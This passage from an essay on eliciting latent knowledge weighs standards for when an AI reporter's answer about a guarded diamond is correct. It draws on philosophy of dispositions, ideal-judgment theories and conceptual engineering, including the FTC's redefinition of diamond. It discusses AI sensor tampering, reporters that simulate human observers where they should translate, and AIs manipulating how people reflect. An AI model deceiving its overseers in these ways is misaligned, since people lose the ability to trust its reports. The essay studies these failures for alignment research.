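1. **One more real sensor.** The answer is yes if HumanAnswer(q, ω and r₁) is yes, where r₁ is the reading of a second sensor that exists.
2. **Any sensor from a specified set K.** The answer is yes if HumanAnswer(q, ω and rₖ) is yes for every sensor k in K, where rₖ is what k would have shown if someone had installed it.
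3. **An ideal sensor.** The answer is yes if HumanAnswer(q, ω and r\*) is yes, where r\* is the reading of a perfect sensor that we add to the world by stipulation, and that nothing in the world responds to.

In the table, the first version uses a second camera, and the second version uses a camera, a scale and a scratch test. These observations are all made on Friday, while the ideal sensor runs from Monday to Friday.

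| Case | One more real sensor | Any sensor from the set | Ideal sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | No, unless the thief altered it too | No, unless the thief would have altered any of them | No |
| The glass copy | Yes | No, if the scratch test would have worked | No |
| The swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rebuild | Yes | Yes | Whatever people would decide after watching |
| The mimic | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the sensor reads |

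The second camera fails on the glass copy because it only provides another view of the glass. A larger set of sensors does better but causes false alarms. If K contains 100 sensors and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a theft, at least one will do so in 63% of ordinary runs. In those runs, people who believe what they see will deny that the diamond is there.

The ideal sensor gets the swap right mainly because it runs all week. An ordinary, unaltered camera recording from Monday to Friday would also have shown someone exchanging the stones. In the rebuild, people would watch the atoms being replaced and still have to decide whether the result was the same diamond, because better observation would give them all the facts but add nothing to their concept.

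An ideal sensor would expose the mimic only if "ideal" means that it reads the arrangement of the atoms without affecting the machines at all. No physical instrument does this. A sensor that measures weight, hardness or reflected light will indicate a diamond, because the mimic reproduces every measurement. A scratch test isn't ideal in this sense, since the stone has to respond to the sapphire.

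Such a sensor would be a display of the predictor's own model. If it listed the position of every atom, a jeweller from before atomic chemistry would learn nothing useful. If it had a light that came on only for diamonds, someone would already have decided which arrangements of atoms count as diamonds, which is the translation the standard was supposed to avoid.

### Asking about a sensor that does not exist

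Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but did not want to rely on them. Extra sensors may stop helping once an AI's plans are sophisticated enough. They also did not want people to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

Others suggested asking the predictor about sensors that nobody has installed. People would install real sensors in random places, train a model to predict each one's reading from its description, and then ask the model about any sensor they liked. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes ways this could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

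One problem is that the model may assign a very low probability to the sensor's existence. Suppose it puts the odds against a ceiling camera at a million to one. Suppose also that people always enter a description of a camera that exists, and that one time in 1,000 they enter a description of one that doesn't. When the model receives a description of a ceiling camera, a false entry is about 1,000 times as likely as a real camera. The model will therefore forecast whatever tends to appear in the records after a false entry, perhaps a blank frame, and its forecast won't depend on the diamond.

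The model could instead assume that the camera exists, despite all its evidence. It might then draw other strange conclusions, such as that it is looking at a different vault. The owner wants it to imagine the same world with the camera added, but it never had to do that in training, where every sensor was real. The problem is worse for an ideal sensor, because people could not have built one.

A predictor that compares possible actions already has to predict the results of actions nobody takes, so it may be able to answer some questions of this kind. Christiano and colleagues expect counterfactual questions to become much harder when they involve other agents who are also weighing several options, such as the thief in the vault example.

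The second objection applies even to a model that reasons perfectly about counterfactuals. Suppose that whoever took the diamond would have found and altered any additional camera. That camera would then have shown a diamond, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that this altered reading may be the correct answer. If so, the predictor has made no mistake, but the standard still counts the missing diamond as present because people would have been fooled again.

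The last objection is that there are kinds of tampering no possible sensor could reveal. ARC's example is a room in which tiny machines have replaced every object. If someone broke an egg, the machines would imitate the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk.

### When looking changes what is there

Philosophers had the same trouble defining dispositions, properties such as being fragile or poisonous. The simple conditional analysis defines a disposition by what would happen in a test. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The standard for the vault has the same form, with looking as the test and what people conclude as the result.

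In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting the simple analysis. Martin's example was an electro-fink, a device that detects when something is about to touch a dead wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if anything touched it, but it isn't live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes this from three other kinds of interference, and each of the four has a counterpart in the vault.

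| Interference | Original example | In the vault | What people would find | What is there before they look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | A device makes a dead wire live just before anything touches it | A thief leaves glass on the pedestal but puts the diamond back before each inspection | A diamond | Glass |
| Reverse fink | A device makes a live wire dead just before anything touches it | A mechanism drops the diamond into a safe whenever the door opens | An empty pedestal | The diamond |
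| Mask | Packing stops a fragile glass from breaking | Someone has put a box over the diamond | A box | The diamond |
| Mimicker | A man who hates styrofoam hears someone strike a dish and tears it apart | A screen shows a recording | A diamond | Nothing |

Robert Shope named the general mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It means defining a property by what would happen in a test and forgetting that the test may affect whether the thing has the property.

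Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the apparent counterexamples are real ones. On their view, a glass in protective packing is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck. In Lewis's counterexample, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is a perfect copy of the others from the same production line, and the sorcerer has done nothing to it yet, so Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are.

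Whoever is right about glasses, the defence doesn't work for diamonds. It would mean that the diamond is on the pedestal all night, even while it is in the thief's house, because the thief would bring it back if anyone came to look. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek argues that finks don't refute the analysis of "disposed to conduct when touched", but do show that an ordinary ascription such as "the wire is live" can't simply mean that the wire would conduct. Like "live", "there" describes how things are now, whether or not anyone checks.

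Experiments can interfere as well. Suppose the owner asks a second AI to design an experiment that would show whether the sensors are wrong. The Alignment Research Center points out that the experiment might tamper with the vault and produce convincing signs of a problem that didn't exist before. If some experiment could do this in any vault, the owner learns nothing about this vault from the fact that one exists.

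Counting the steps needed to expose tampering can make a heavily tampered vault look safer than an untouched one. The measure relies on real tampering taking fewer steps to expose than to fake. In ARC's example, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering leaves a situation that takes N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps. After 2,100, it takes 200, while someone could tamper with an untouched vault in little more than 100.

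### What to hold fixed while people look

Lewis's own repair keeps the test but holds the relevant property fixed. A glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B, such as a certain molecular structure, and if it were struck and kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and the spell didn't change its structure.

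For the vault, we could ask what people would see if they looked and the pedestal's contents stayed as they were. In the case of the thief who returns the diamond for inspections, they would see glass, which is correct. But Lewis warns against holding too much fixed. If a glass kept its entire intrinsic character when someone struck it, it couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. If nothing in the vault could change, no stone could scratch the sapphire. Martin had already warned that the definition becomes circular if the glass's *dispositions* must stay fixed. Holding fixed whether the diamond is there is circular in the same way.

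We may also have to assume that the observer's abilities stay the same. Lewis reports an example of Kripke's, a shade called "killer yellow" that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. Nobody would ever have the sensation of yellow from it, but Lewis thinks a disc of that colour could still be disposed to produce the sensation in an observer who remained able to have it. Chisholm's point about numb fingers is the same, except that here looking at the colour is what harms the observer.

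The repair works for finks but is less convincing for masks and mimickers. A glass in packing keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis replies to the styrofoam dish example that being fragile means breaking by a certain "direct and standard process", which doesn't include a man tearing the dish apart. A similar requirement would exclude the screen, since light from a diamond reaching the camera is what normally leads people to conclude that a diamond is there. But then the usual cause of the observation would fix the referent, as in ARC's causal-history standard, and the extra observation would add little. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* says that the conditional analysis is now widely considered false.

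Another approach uses the theory of counterfactuals developed by Stalnaker and David Lewis, and considers the possible worlds most like ours in which people look. Whether this helps depends on which similarities count. Suppose there is an extra camera. In one world the thief is as careful as ever and tampers with it, while in another the thief overlooks it and the pedestal is as empty as it is in ours. The second world gives the right answer, but the main reason to call it closer is that it matches ours in what is on the pedestal and what the camera can capture of it.

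We could also count only observations that people make before any interference, but this assumes we can already say what counts as interference. A guard who cleans the lens and a thief who covers it with a picture both change what the camera shows, but only the thief stops the image from depending on what is in the room. An early look can also miss the theft because the diamond is still there. If people look halfway through a plan, they may disturb it. The Alignment Research Center notes that some plans may be so brittle that any small change leads to no tampering. People would then find the vault untouched because their looking had prevented the tampering.

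Causal models make the assumption easiest to see. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses them to deal with masks and mimickers, and Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, offers a related treatment that also covers finks. In such a model, an intervention sets a variable directly, whatever its usual causes, and lets the effects follow. Let L be 1 if someone looks and 0 if not, let D be what is on the pedestal, and let R be what people see. With the thief who returns the diamond for inspections:

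D = diamond if L = 1, and glass if L = 0

R = D

If we set L to 1, R is "diamond", which is the wrong answer for an ordinary night. If we also hold D, what is on the pedestal, at its actual value, R is "glass", which is right. But to hold D fixed, we need a model with a variable for it. People's own model has one but may leave out the thief's methods. The predictor's model includes those methods, but nobody has yet identified D in it.

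A very fast sensor would avoid this. We could take the predictor's complete state at one instant, add a camera, and read the camera before anything has time to respond. This holds everything else fixed without requiring us to identify the diamond. We would only need to locate the pedestal in the predictor's model and describe a working camera in the model's terms, which may be easier than locating the diamond. The method would handle both the screen and the thief who returns the stone for inspections. A good glass copy would still pass because it looks like a diamond in a picture. A scratch test could expose the copy, but it takes long enough for someone to interfere.

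## What people would judge after learning the machine's model

A list of every atom on the pedestal would be useless to a jeweller from before atomic chemistry, but the jeweller could learn chemistry. This suggests a standard under which the correct answer is what people would say if they had the extra evidence, understood the situation in the machine's terms, and had reflected well.

The standard is a proposal for the map from machine histories to human answers. For a question q and a machine history s′:

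J(q, s′) = the answer people would give to q if they understood s′ and had reflected well

A human simulator predicts what people would say if they saw only O′(s′), the footage that s′ would produce. Under J, they would learn s′ itself, including any thief or screen. Suppose the footage shows a diamond, but the predictor assigns a 90% probability to the footage being a recording and the pedestal being empty. People would answer "no" for the histories with a recording and "yes" for the others, so the reporter should give a 10% probability that the diamond is there.

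| Case | What the judges would learn | Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | The pedestal is empty | No |
| The glass copy | The object has no carbon lattice | No |
| The swap | The owner's stone left the vault | No |
| The rebuild | The structure lasted, but the atoms did not | Depends on what they decide a diamond can survive |
| The mimic | Tiny machines imitate a diamond | No, unless they come to use "diamond" more broadly |

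Anyone who knows what happened can answer in the screen, glass copy and swap cases. In the rebuild and mimic cases, judges who know all the facts still have to decide, so the answer may depend on who they are and how they learned.

### Earlier theories of ideal judgment

In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. He also discussed a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. At first, he thought it would not be false to call this diamond soft, since nobody ever tested it, but he later held that it was hard because it would have resisted a scratch. Most owners will never study the predictor's model, so the standard for the vault has to follow Peirce's later view and depend on what they would conclude if they did.

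Other philosophers applied similar ideas to value. Byrne's *Interpretivism* gives the example of a theory on which something is morally good if and only if an idealized, impartial human would judge it good. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He accepted that people's dispositions might differ, in which case what is valuable would depend on who "we" are.

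Chalmers extends the idea to every subject with his scrutability thesis, the claim that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a full enough description of the world. He imagines a "Cosmoscope", a device that stores this description, zooms in on any place and simulates any experience. Someone with a Cosmoscope could look inside the vault and recognise a diamond without first defining the word. Chalmers points out that people classify cases without definitions all the time. For example, if a man happens to read the right time off a stopped clock, most people agree that he doesn't know the time, although philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without success.

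If Chalmers is right, the owner's concept already determines an answer for any case described fully enough, even if the answer is that the case is borderline. But the vault's judges would be working from the predictor's model, which may contain nothing about conscious experience, and they would lack the unlimited memory and patience of an ideal reasoner.

### Does ideal judgment make the answer correct?

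In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalizes this question. Wright starts from what he calls the Basic Equation:

x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

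Socrates and Euthyphro could both accept an equation of this form while still disagreeing about which side explains the other. If the judgment explains the fact, as it may for colours, a judge under the right conditions can't be wrong. But even the best judge can be wrong about a fact that doesn't depend on the judgment, such as whether a surface is square.

"Diamond" seems to belong with "square". If a theft left no trace in the inputs to the predictor, even people who had learned the predictor's model perfectly and reflected for years would wrongly conclude that the diamond was still there.

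Mark Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like "red", noticed another problem with defining concepts by people's judgments. People want to say that a thing looks red because it is red. If being red is just a disposition to look red, it is unclear how it can also cause the thing to look red. Similarly, the owner wants the diamond's presence to cause the judges to conclude that it is there.

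Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes a view on which people's responses determine which property "red" names, but the property may be purely physical, such as the way a surface reflects light. Speakers intend to name something objective, so when their impressions conflict, they look for reasons to discount some of them. The favourable conditions for judging are those that best help speakers settle on one objective property.

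This works well for "diamond." People's informed judgments would help determine that the word refers to a carbon lattice, and whether the vault held a diamond would then depend on whether it contained such a lattice.

"Happy" is a harder case than "diamond." Suppose an AI secretly gives the owner a drug that keeps them cheerful. Judges who know every fact about the owner's brain might still disagree about whether the owner is happy, and there may be no single objective property for them to settle on. Perhaps the owner is happy only if they would still approve of their life after learning about the drug. In that case, the owner's judgment partly determines whether they are happy, so an AI that controlled how the owner reflected could make "the owner is happy" true, whereas controlling how people reflected about the diamond would only make them wrong about it.

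### Ways to educate the judges

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get labels from people who understand more than an ordinary observer. They wanted the labels as training data for a reporter, not as a definition of a correct answer, but each proposal also describes a possible judge.

The simplest approach is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator then labels the example correctly, though the observer would have gotten it wrong. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating an observer who checks all 100 flaws. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows, such as a way to corrupt the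 computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest and safe, but they worry that training a network to explain why a protein folds as it does, for example, may take far more computation than training one to predict how it folds. With limited computation, people might therefore never learn as much as the predictor has, and a reporter could learn to simulate these better-educated people instead of translating.

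Another proposal, imitative generalization, searches directly for what people should learn:

1. Consider the possible changes to a person's model of the world.
2. Train a system to forecast what predictions a person, with AI help, would make after adopting any given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions.

People would then operate the vault with the new model and label the results. But the model that predicts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could forecast the footage extremely well and still not know how to answer the owner's question.

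Christiano and colleagues compare learning the machine's model to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. People could watch themselves walking around while they inspected the code, and the right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years. This isn't enough for Christiano and colleagues, who want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model. They admit that this effectively returns them to the problem they started with.

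The standard has the same gap because it assumes that people who understand the machine's model can connect it to diamonds, and making that connection is the original problem. They may well succeed, but the standard doesn't explain what would make their judgment correct.

### When learning changes the concept

Two apprentice jewellers, Anna and Ben, could learn the same facts in different orders. Anna first learns that a carbon lattice explains why the stones in the shop are hard and sparkling. When she later hears about mimics, she calls them fakes. Ben spends years cutting and selling mimics alongside other stones, and calls them all diamonds. When he later learns chemistry, he concludes that there are two kinds of diamond, as there are two kinds of jade. Neither has reasoned badly, but they disagree about whether mimics are diamonds.

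Learning chemistry changed how Anna uses the word "diamond", since she now cares more about the lattice than the sparkle. If we object that Ben has changed the concept, and require judges to apply the one the owner had when asking the question, we need a reason to count Anna's lessons as learning about diamonds and Ben's as a change of subject. Under the causal theory, the reason would be that the original stones had a lattice and contained no tiny machines. But then the original stones, rather than the judges, would fix what "diamond" refers to.

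Learning more of the machine's model doesn't always make a person a better judge. Someone who had fully absorbed a model of constantly changing fields might stop thinking in terms of lasting objects and deny that any diamond is "still" anywhere, which would make their judgment useless to the diamond's owner.

We could treat disagreeing judges as Field treated the two candidates for "mass", and report that a question is unsettled unless all suitable judges agree. Anna and Ben agree about the screen, so their dispute over the mimic doesn't make that question unsettled. Jackson and Pettit similarly accept, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that observers may not converge on any one property, so a response-dependent word may not refer to anything. But requiring agreement still means we need a rule for who counts as a suitable judge, because otherwise one brainwashed judge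 would be enough to make every question unsettled.

### Delegating to wiser people

Some questions are too hard for anyone alive today, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues suggest handing them on to wiser people through a chain of delegates:

1. The owner looks at the futures that the AI is considering and asks simple questions about the next 24 hours. In one future the AI locks the door, and in another it doesn't and the owner misses a meal.
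2. From all these futures, the owner picks the person they would most like to decide for them, usually a version of themselves from the near future. This person is H₁.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same set of futures. That person is H₂.
4. The process continues through H₃, H₄ and so on for a long time, until it reaches a final delegate, H_limit.
5. The AI chooses the action that it predicts H_limit would like most.

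Each delegate only has to judge what happens in the near future, but later delegates may understand things that the owner can't. The proposal assumes that people are basically reasonable and that an AI can keep them safe fairly easily while they think. The AI can protect people, gather resources for them and let them decide later, without predicting their final conclusions in any detail. That is a sensible way to choose actions, but a reporter that has to report today whether the owner is happy can't wait for H_limit.

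Small errors could also add up. If delegates hand over once a day and one handover in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of at least one error within ten years is about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow. This is a fair defence of the chain as a way to make decisions, but it is less convincing if the chain is meant to define the right answer, because a chain can only go wrong if something other than its own outcome makes an answer right.

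### Manipulation along the way

Suppose the owner watches a ten-second advertisement designed by someone who wants more paperclips in the universe. Five years later, after what looks like normal reflection, the owner decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A reporter that answers only narrow questions would not reveal this manipulation, because it can't distinguish a clever plan that people don't understand from random noise.

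Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the owner with versions of the owner who watched other advertisements. Before watching any advertisement, the owner has no strong preference among these versions, and almost none of them would come to care about paperclips. The one who does is therefore suspect, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

However, an unusual outcome isn't always the result of manipulation. Imagine that a slight change in the air would slowly drive people mad without any obvious symptoms. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, the normal one will be among the few that keep people sane, so averaging over all the atmospheres would favour the conclusions of mad judges. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions close to those people are adapted to. That seems reasonable, but it adds another judgment about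 which influences on reflection are good.

An AI might also find it easier to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. Christiano and colleagues propose to prevent this by having people from one possible future evaluate a different one, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating people in the future being evaluated.

### What counts as reflecting well

If "reflecting well" just means "reflecting in whatever way leads to the right answer", the Basic Equation is true of every concept and therefore uninformative. Wright therefore rules out what Byrne calls trivializing "whatever it takes" conditions. For colours, Wright can list conditions that don't mention the right answer, such as normal eyesight, a stationary surface, and outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Nobody has a comparable list for understanding a predictor's model.

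People's approval of a method of reflection after using it is too weak a test of the method, since someone who has been brainwashed may approve of brainwashing. People could rely on the methods they approve of now, but these may conflict with one another or contain mistakes, and reflection would then have no authority to correct them. Checking these methods through further reflection would also require a method. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often in the here and now.

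Carlsmith's conclusion is about values, and the regress is less serious for diamonds. Pettit's account of favourable conditions gives people a reason to prefer some lessons to others, since some help them settle on one objective property. But a thief could teach everyone to call cut glass "diamond", and they would still all agree on an objective property. For the moral case, Byrne suggests defining the ideal judge as an idealized version of people as they actually are. If the judge of what counts as a diamond were defined the same way, the thief would gain nothing by changing how people talk, as with Chalmers's way of finding primary intensions.

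### Extending concepts the way people do

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that extending concepts to new cases is a normal part of philosophy. Philosophers start with judgments about particular cases, propose a principle, try it on stranger cases, and revise the judgments or the principle until they fit together. AI systems will often have to extend human concepts too, sometimes in situations that no person can understand. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still care that an AI does it their way. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection.

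Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be capable of extending human concepts as people would, because they will know how people would do it. The harder task is to make sure they actually extend them that way. People also differ in how they would extend their concepts, and Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do to the question of whom it should be aligned to.

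An AI can't always solve the problem by asking people, because their answer may depend on how the AI explains the situation. If the AI knows in advance which answer each explanation will produce, its choice of explanation determines the answer they give.

Carlsmith adds in a note that there may be no true answer to whether some of our concepts still apply after a change in scientific ontology. Whether they apply may depend partly on whether people are disposed to keep using them. If this is true of the rebuild, ideal judges would be deciding how to use the word from then on, rather than discovering whether the diamond survived.

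Carlsmith also thinks that borderline cases often matter less than they seem to, since the features that make a case borderline may also make it less important. This is plausible for cases that arise by accident. But a thief has a reason to look for borderline cases, and a search procedure that tries thousands of plans until one gets a "yes" also selects for them. Carlsmith himself expects maximization to push concepts towards strange cases.

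### The Counterexample Game

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is optimistic about AI philosophers, partly because philosophy doesn't require physical experiments, so it could go quickly. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models improve an analysis when they keep working on it. They wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated.

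In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, totaling 6,000 cycles. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds, totaling 1,200 cycles. Opus 4.5 also rated the results.

| Mixed models, as rated by Opus 4.5 | At the start | After about 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
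| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

The ratings for accuracy rose only slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the definitions turned into lists of special cases. So the drop in valid counterexamples doesn't seem to reflect much better definitions, even though a good definition should have few. When Opus worked against itself, 36% of the counterexamples were valid overall, compared with 21% for the mixed models, but this rate also fell as the rounds went on. Seeing the earlier rounds made almost no difference in either version.

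Some definitions were more stable than others. Opus made giving up resentment a condition of forgiveness in almost every chain, but its requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

These results don't refute Chalmers, who only needs people to classify cases correctly, not to define their concepts. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't ask people to play the same game for comparison. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

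The ratings are more relevant to the vault. Five people with philosophical training, including both authors, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples and accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 ratings where a person and Opus disagreed, the person rejected the counterexample. The people didn't agree closely with one another either. Pairs of them scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

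One counterexample was about children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus said it is, and appealed to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. If Opus had been answering on people's behalf, most of these five would have rejected its confident answer.

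## Whether a translation should keep human concepts or improve them

A translator could work out exactly what people mean by a word and still serve them badly, because the concept itself may be confused. Abram Demski gives the example of depression in a follow-up to Wentworth's post, also called *The Pointers Problem*. People think of depression as a single hidden condition, but an AI's better model might contain a cluster of linked problems and no variable for depression. If people ask the AI to eliminate depression, Demski doesn't want it to just convince them that they are cured. But if it uses their cruder model, it will treat them less effectively than it could.

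Philosophers call the work of assessing and changing concepts conceptual engineering. It raises the question of whether a translator should answer using the concept people have or a better one. The standards for reference don't settle this.

### Replacing a concept on purpose

In 1950, Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, in which someone replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. He gave four requirements for the new concept:

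- **Similarity:** people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state many general truths.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the animals it covers have much more in common. Defining diamond as a carbon lattice does well by the same criteria, since it covers nearly all the stones people already called diamonds and explains why they are hard.

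Other projects have moral aims. In 2000, Sally Haslanger proposed defining a woman as, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She offered the definition as a tool for fighting injustice, not as a report of ordinary usage. It excludes any woman whom nobody subordinates, so it departs from ordinary usage much further than the zoologists' "fish" does.

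Herman Cappelen describes conceptual engineering as assessing concepts and then improving them. But he thinks people have little control over the results, because a word's meaning depends partly on its history and on the world around its speakers.

### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. If someone says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart, a physiology textbook won't help them. Similarly, an owner who asks about Grandmother's diamond is not asking whether the vault contains a carbon lattice.

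Carnap compared everyday language to a pocket knife, which is handy for many jobs but worse than a specialised tool for some of them. This is a good reason to offer people new concepts, but it doesn't justify a translator that replaces their existing ones without telling anyone.

Cappelen replies to Strawson that a topic can stay the same when a concept's boundaries change. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, but people before and after the change were all talking about planets. That seems right, but people who share a topic can still give different answers to the same question. Suppose a vault contains seven mined diamonds and five laboratory-grown ones. Someone who counts only mined stones will say it holds seven diamonds, and someone who counts both kinds will say twelve. Both are talking about diamonds, but an owner who expects one count and gets the other has been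 misinformed.

Another reply is that a new concept stays on the same subject if it does the same job as the old one. In *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) identify concepts by their functions and ask how a concept can keep working under pressure. Some concepts adapt, while others are defined abstractly enough to stay the same. Their example of the latter is Björn Lundgren's definition of information security as appropriate access, which doesn't mention any particular technology. An owner could similarly define a "safe" vault as one that only people with the owner's permission can enter. The definition would still work after thieves invented tiny machines, though someone would have to decide what counts as permission.

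It is hard to use function to settle whether the subject has changed, because "diamond" has several functions. In the swap, the replacement does everything a workshop needs from a diamond but nothing an heir needs.

### How "diamond" lost the word "natural"

In 1956, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, defined a diamond as a natural mineral made essentially of pure carbon, with a particular crystal structure. Every diamond on the market then came out of the ground, so the word "natural" excluded nothing that anyone was selling.

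By 2018, laboratories were growing diamonds for jewellery. That year, the FTC deleted "natural" from the definition of "diamond" in its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries*. It reasoned that laboratory-grown stones are also diamonds because they have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones.

The change affected sellers less than it might suggest. FTC attorney Reenah Kim told the trade magazine JCK that sellers must still disclose that a laboratory-grown stone was not mined. Kim added that using "real" or "natural" to imply that such a stone is not an actual diamond would probably be deceptive. In National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018), the trade lawyer Sara Yood explains that a seller who uses "diamond" without qualification is "still talking about a natural diamond".

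So a laboratory-grown stone meets the definition of a diamond, but a seller may not call it just "a diamond". Similarly, a stone with fewer than 17 polished facets can meet the definition, but the FTC requires the seller to add a qualifier such as "rough". These rules make sense because the legal test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable buyer, and someone who sees "diamond" on a price tag will probably assume that the stone is both mined and cut.

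The same document defines "pearl" differently. A pearl must have formed without any human cause, so a cultured pearl is not a pearl. Cultured pearls usually differ from natural ones in structure too, because they have a bead of shell at the centre, but the definition would exclude them even if they didn't. The FTC made origin part of what a pearl is, while for diamonds it requires sellers to disclose origin.

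### What graders and traders wanted from the word

The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which created the standard scales for colour and clarity, has changed how it grades and labels laboratory-grown diamonds several times. National Jeweler's *GIA Reverting to More General Terminology for Lab-Grown Diamonds* (2025) gives the history. GIA began grading these stones in 2006, using broader categories than it used for mined ones. In 2019, after the FTC's revision, it replaced "synthetic" with "laboratory-grown" in the title of its reports. In 2020, it started giving both kinds of stone the same detailed grades.

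GIA then reversed that decision. Since October 2025, it has rated laboratory-grown stones only as "Premium" or "Standard", and stones below "Standard" get no rating, according to GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025). A round "Premium" stone needs the best colour grade, D, very high clarity, and excellent cut, polish and symmetry.

One reason was that the old scales no longer distinguished the stones. Of those submitted since 2022, 95% were in the top three colour grades and 98% in the upper part of the clarity scale. GIA also wanted buyers to understand that the two products have different origins. Growers could remove the first reason by making more varied stones, but not the second.

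In September 2026, the World Jewellery Confederation (CIBJO, 2026) decided that "synthetic" should be the only term for manufactured stones with the same composition, properties and structure as natural ones, although national law takes precedence. This reversed its 2010 acceptance of "laboratory-grown" (Jeffay, 2026).

In JCK's *CIBJO Pushes to Replace ‘Laboratory-Grown’ With ‘Synthetic’*, Udi Sheintal, who heads the confederation's diamond commission, defends the decision as "telling the truth to the consumer", because machines in factories make these stones. But the FTC had removed "synthetic" from its list of suggested terms because it thought the word was likely to confuse consumers. Both bodies said they wanted to avoid misleading people, but they made opposite recommendations. Commercial interests were also involved on both sides. A company that grows diamonds had asked the FTC to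 delete "natural", and an association of African diamond producers is among the groups that recommend only "synthetic".

| Purpose | What matters | How it treats a laboratory-grown stone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | What the stone is made of and how its atoms fit together | As a diamond |
| Preventing fraud | What a reasonable buyer would assume | As a diamond whose origin the seller must disclose |
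| Grading and trade | Differences that affect what buyers will pay | As a separate product |

Everyone in this dispute agreed on the facts. A richer model of carbon would not have settled whether the FTC should put origin in the definition or in a disclosure rule, because that depends on what people use the word for.

### Three policies for a translator

A translator that finds a fault in a human concept could answer with the concept as people use it, answer with a better concept instead, or answer with the original concept and separately report that it is misleading.

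Suppose the translator's proposed substitute for "the owner's diamond" is "a carbon lattice with this shape and these flaws".

| Policy | The swap | The rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | "No" | "Your concept doesn't settle this" |
| Substitute | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Answer and report | "No, but the stone there now has an identical structure" | "Your concept doesn't settle this. The structure lasted, but every atom is new" |

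Substitution does badly in the swap because the new concept hides a theft. The concept still meets Carnap's requirements. It is exact and simple, and it supports good predictions about what the stone will do. It is also similar enough to the owner's concept, since Carnap required similarity only in most cases, and the two match on every ordinary day and thefts are rare.

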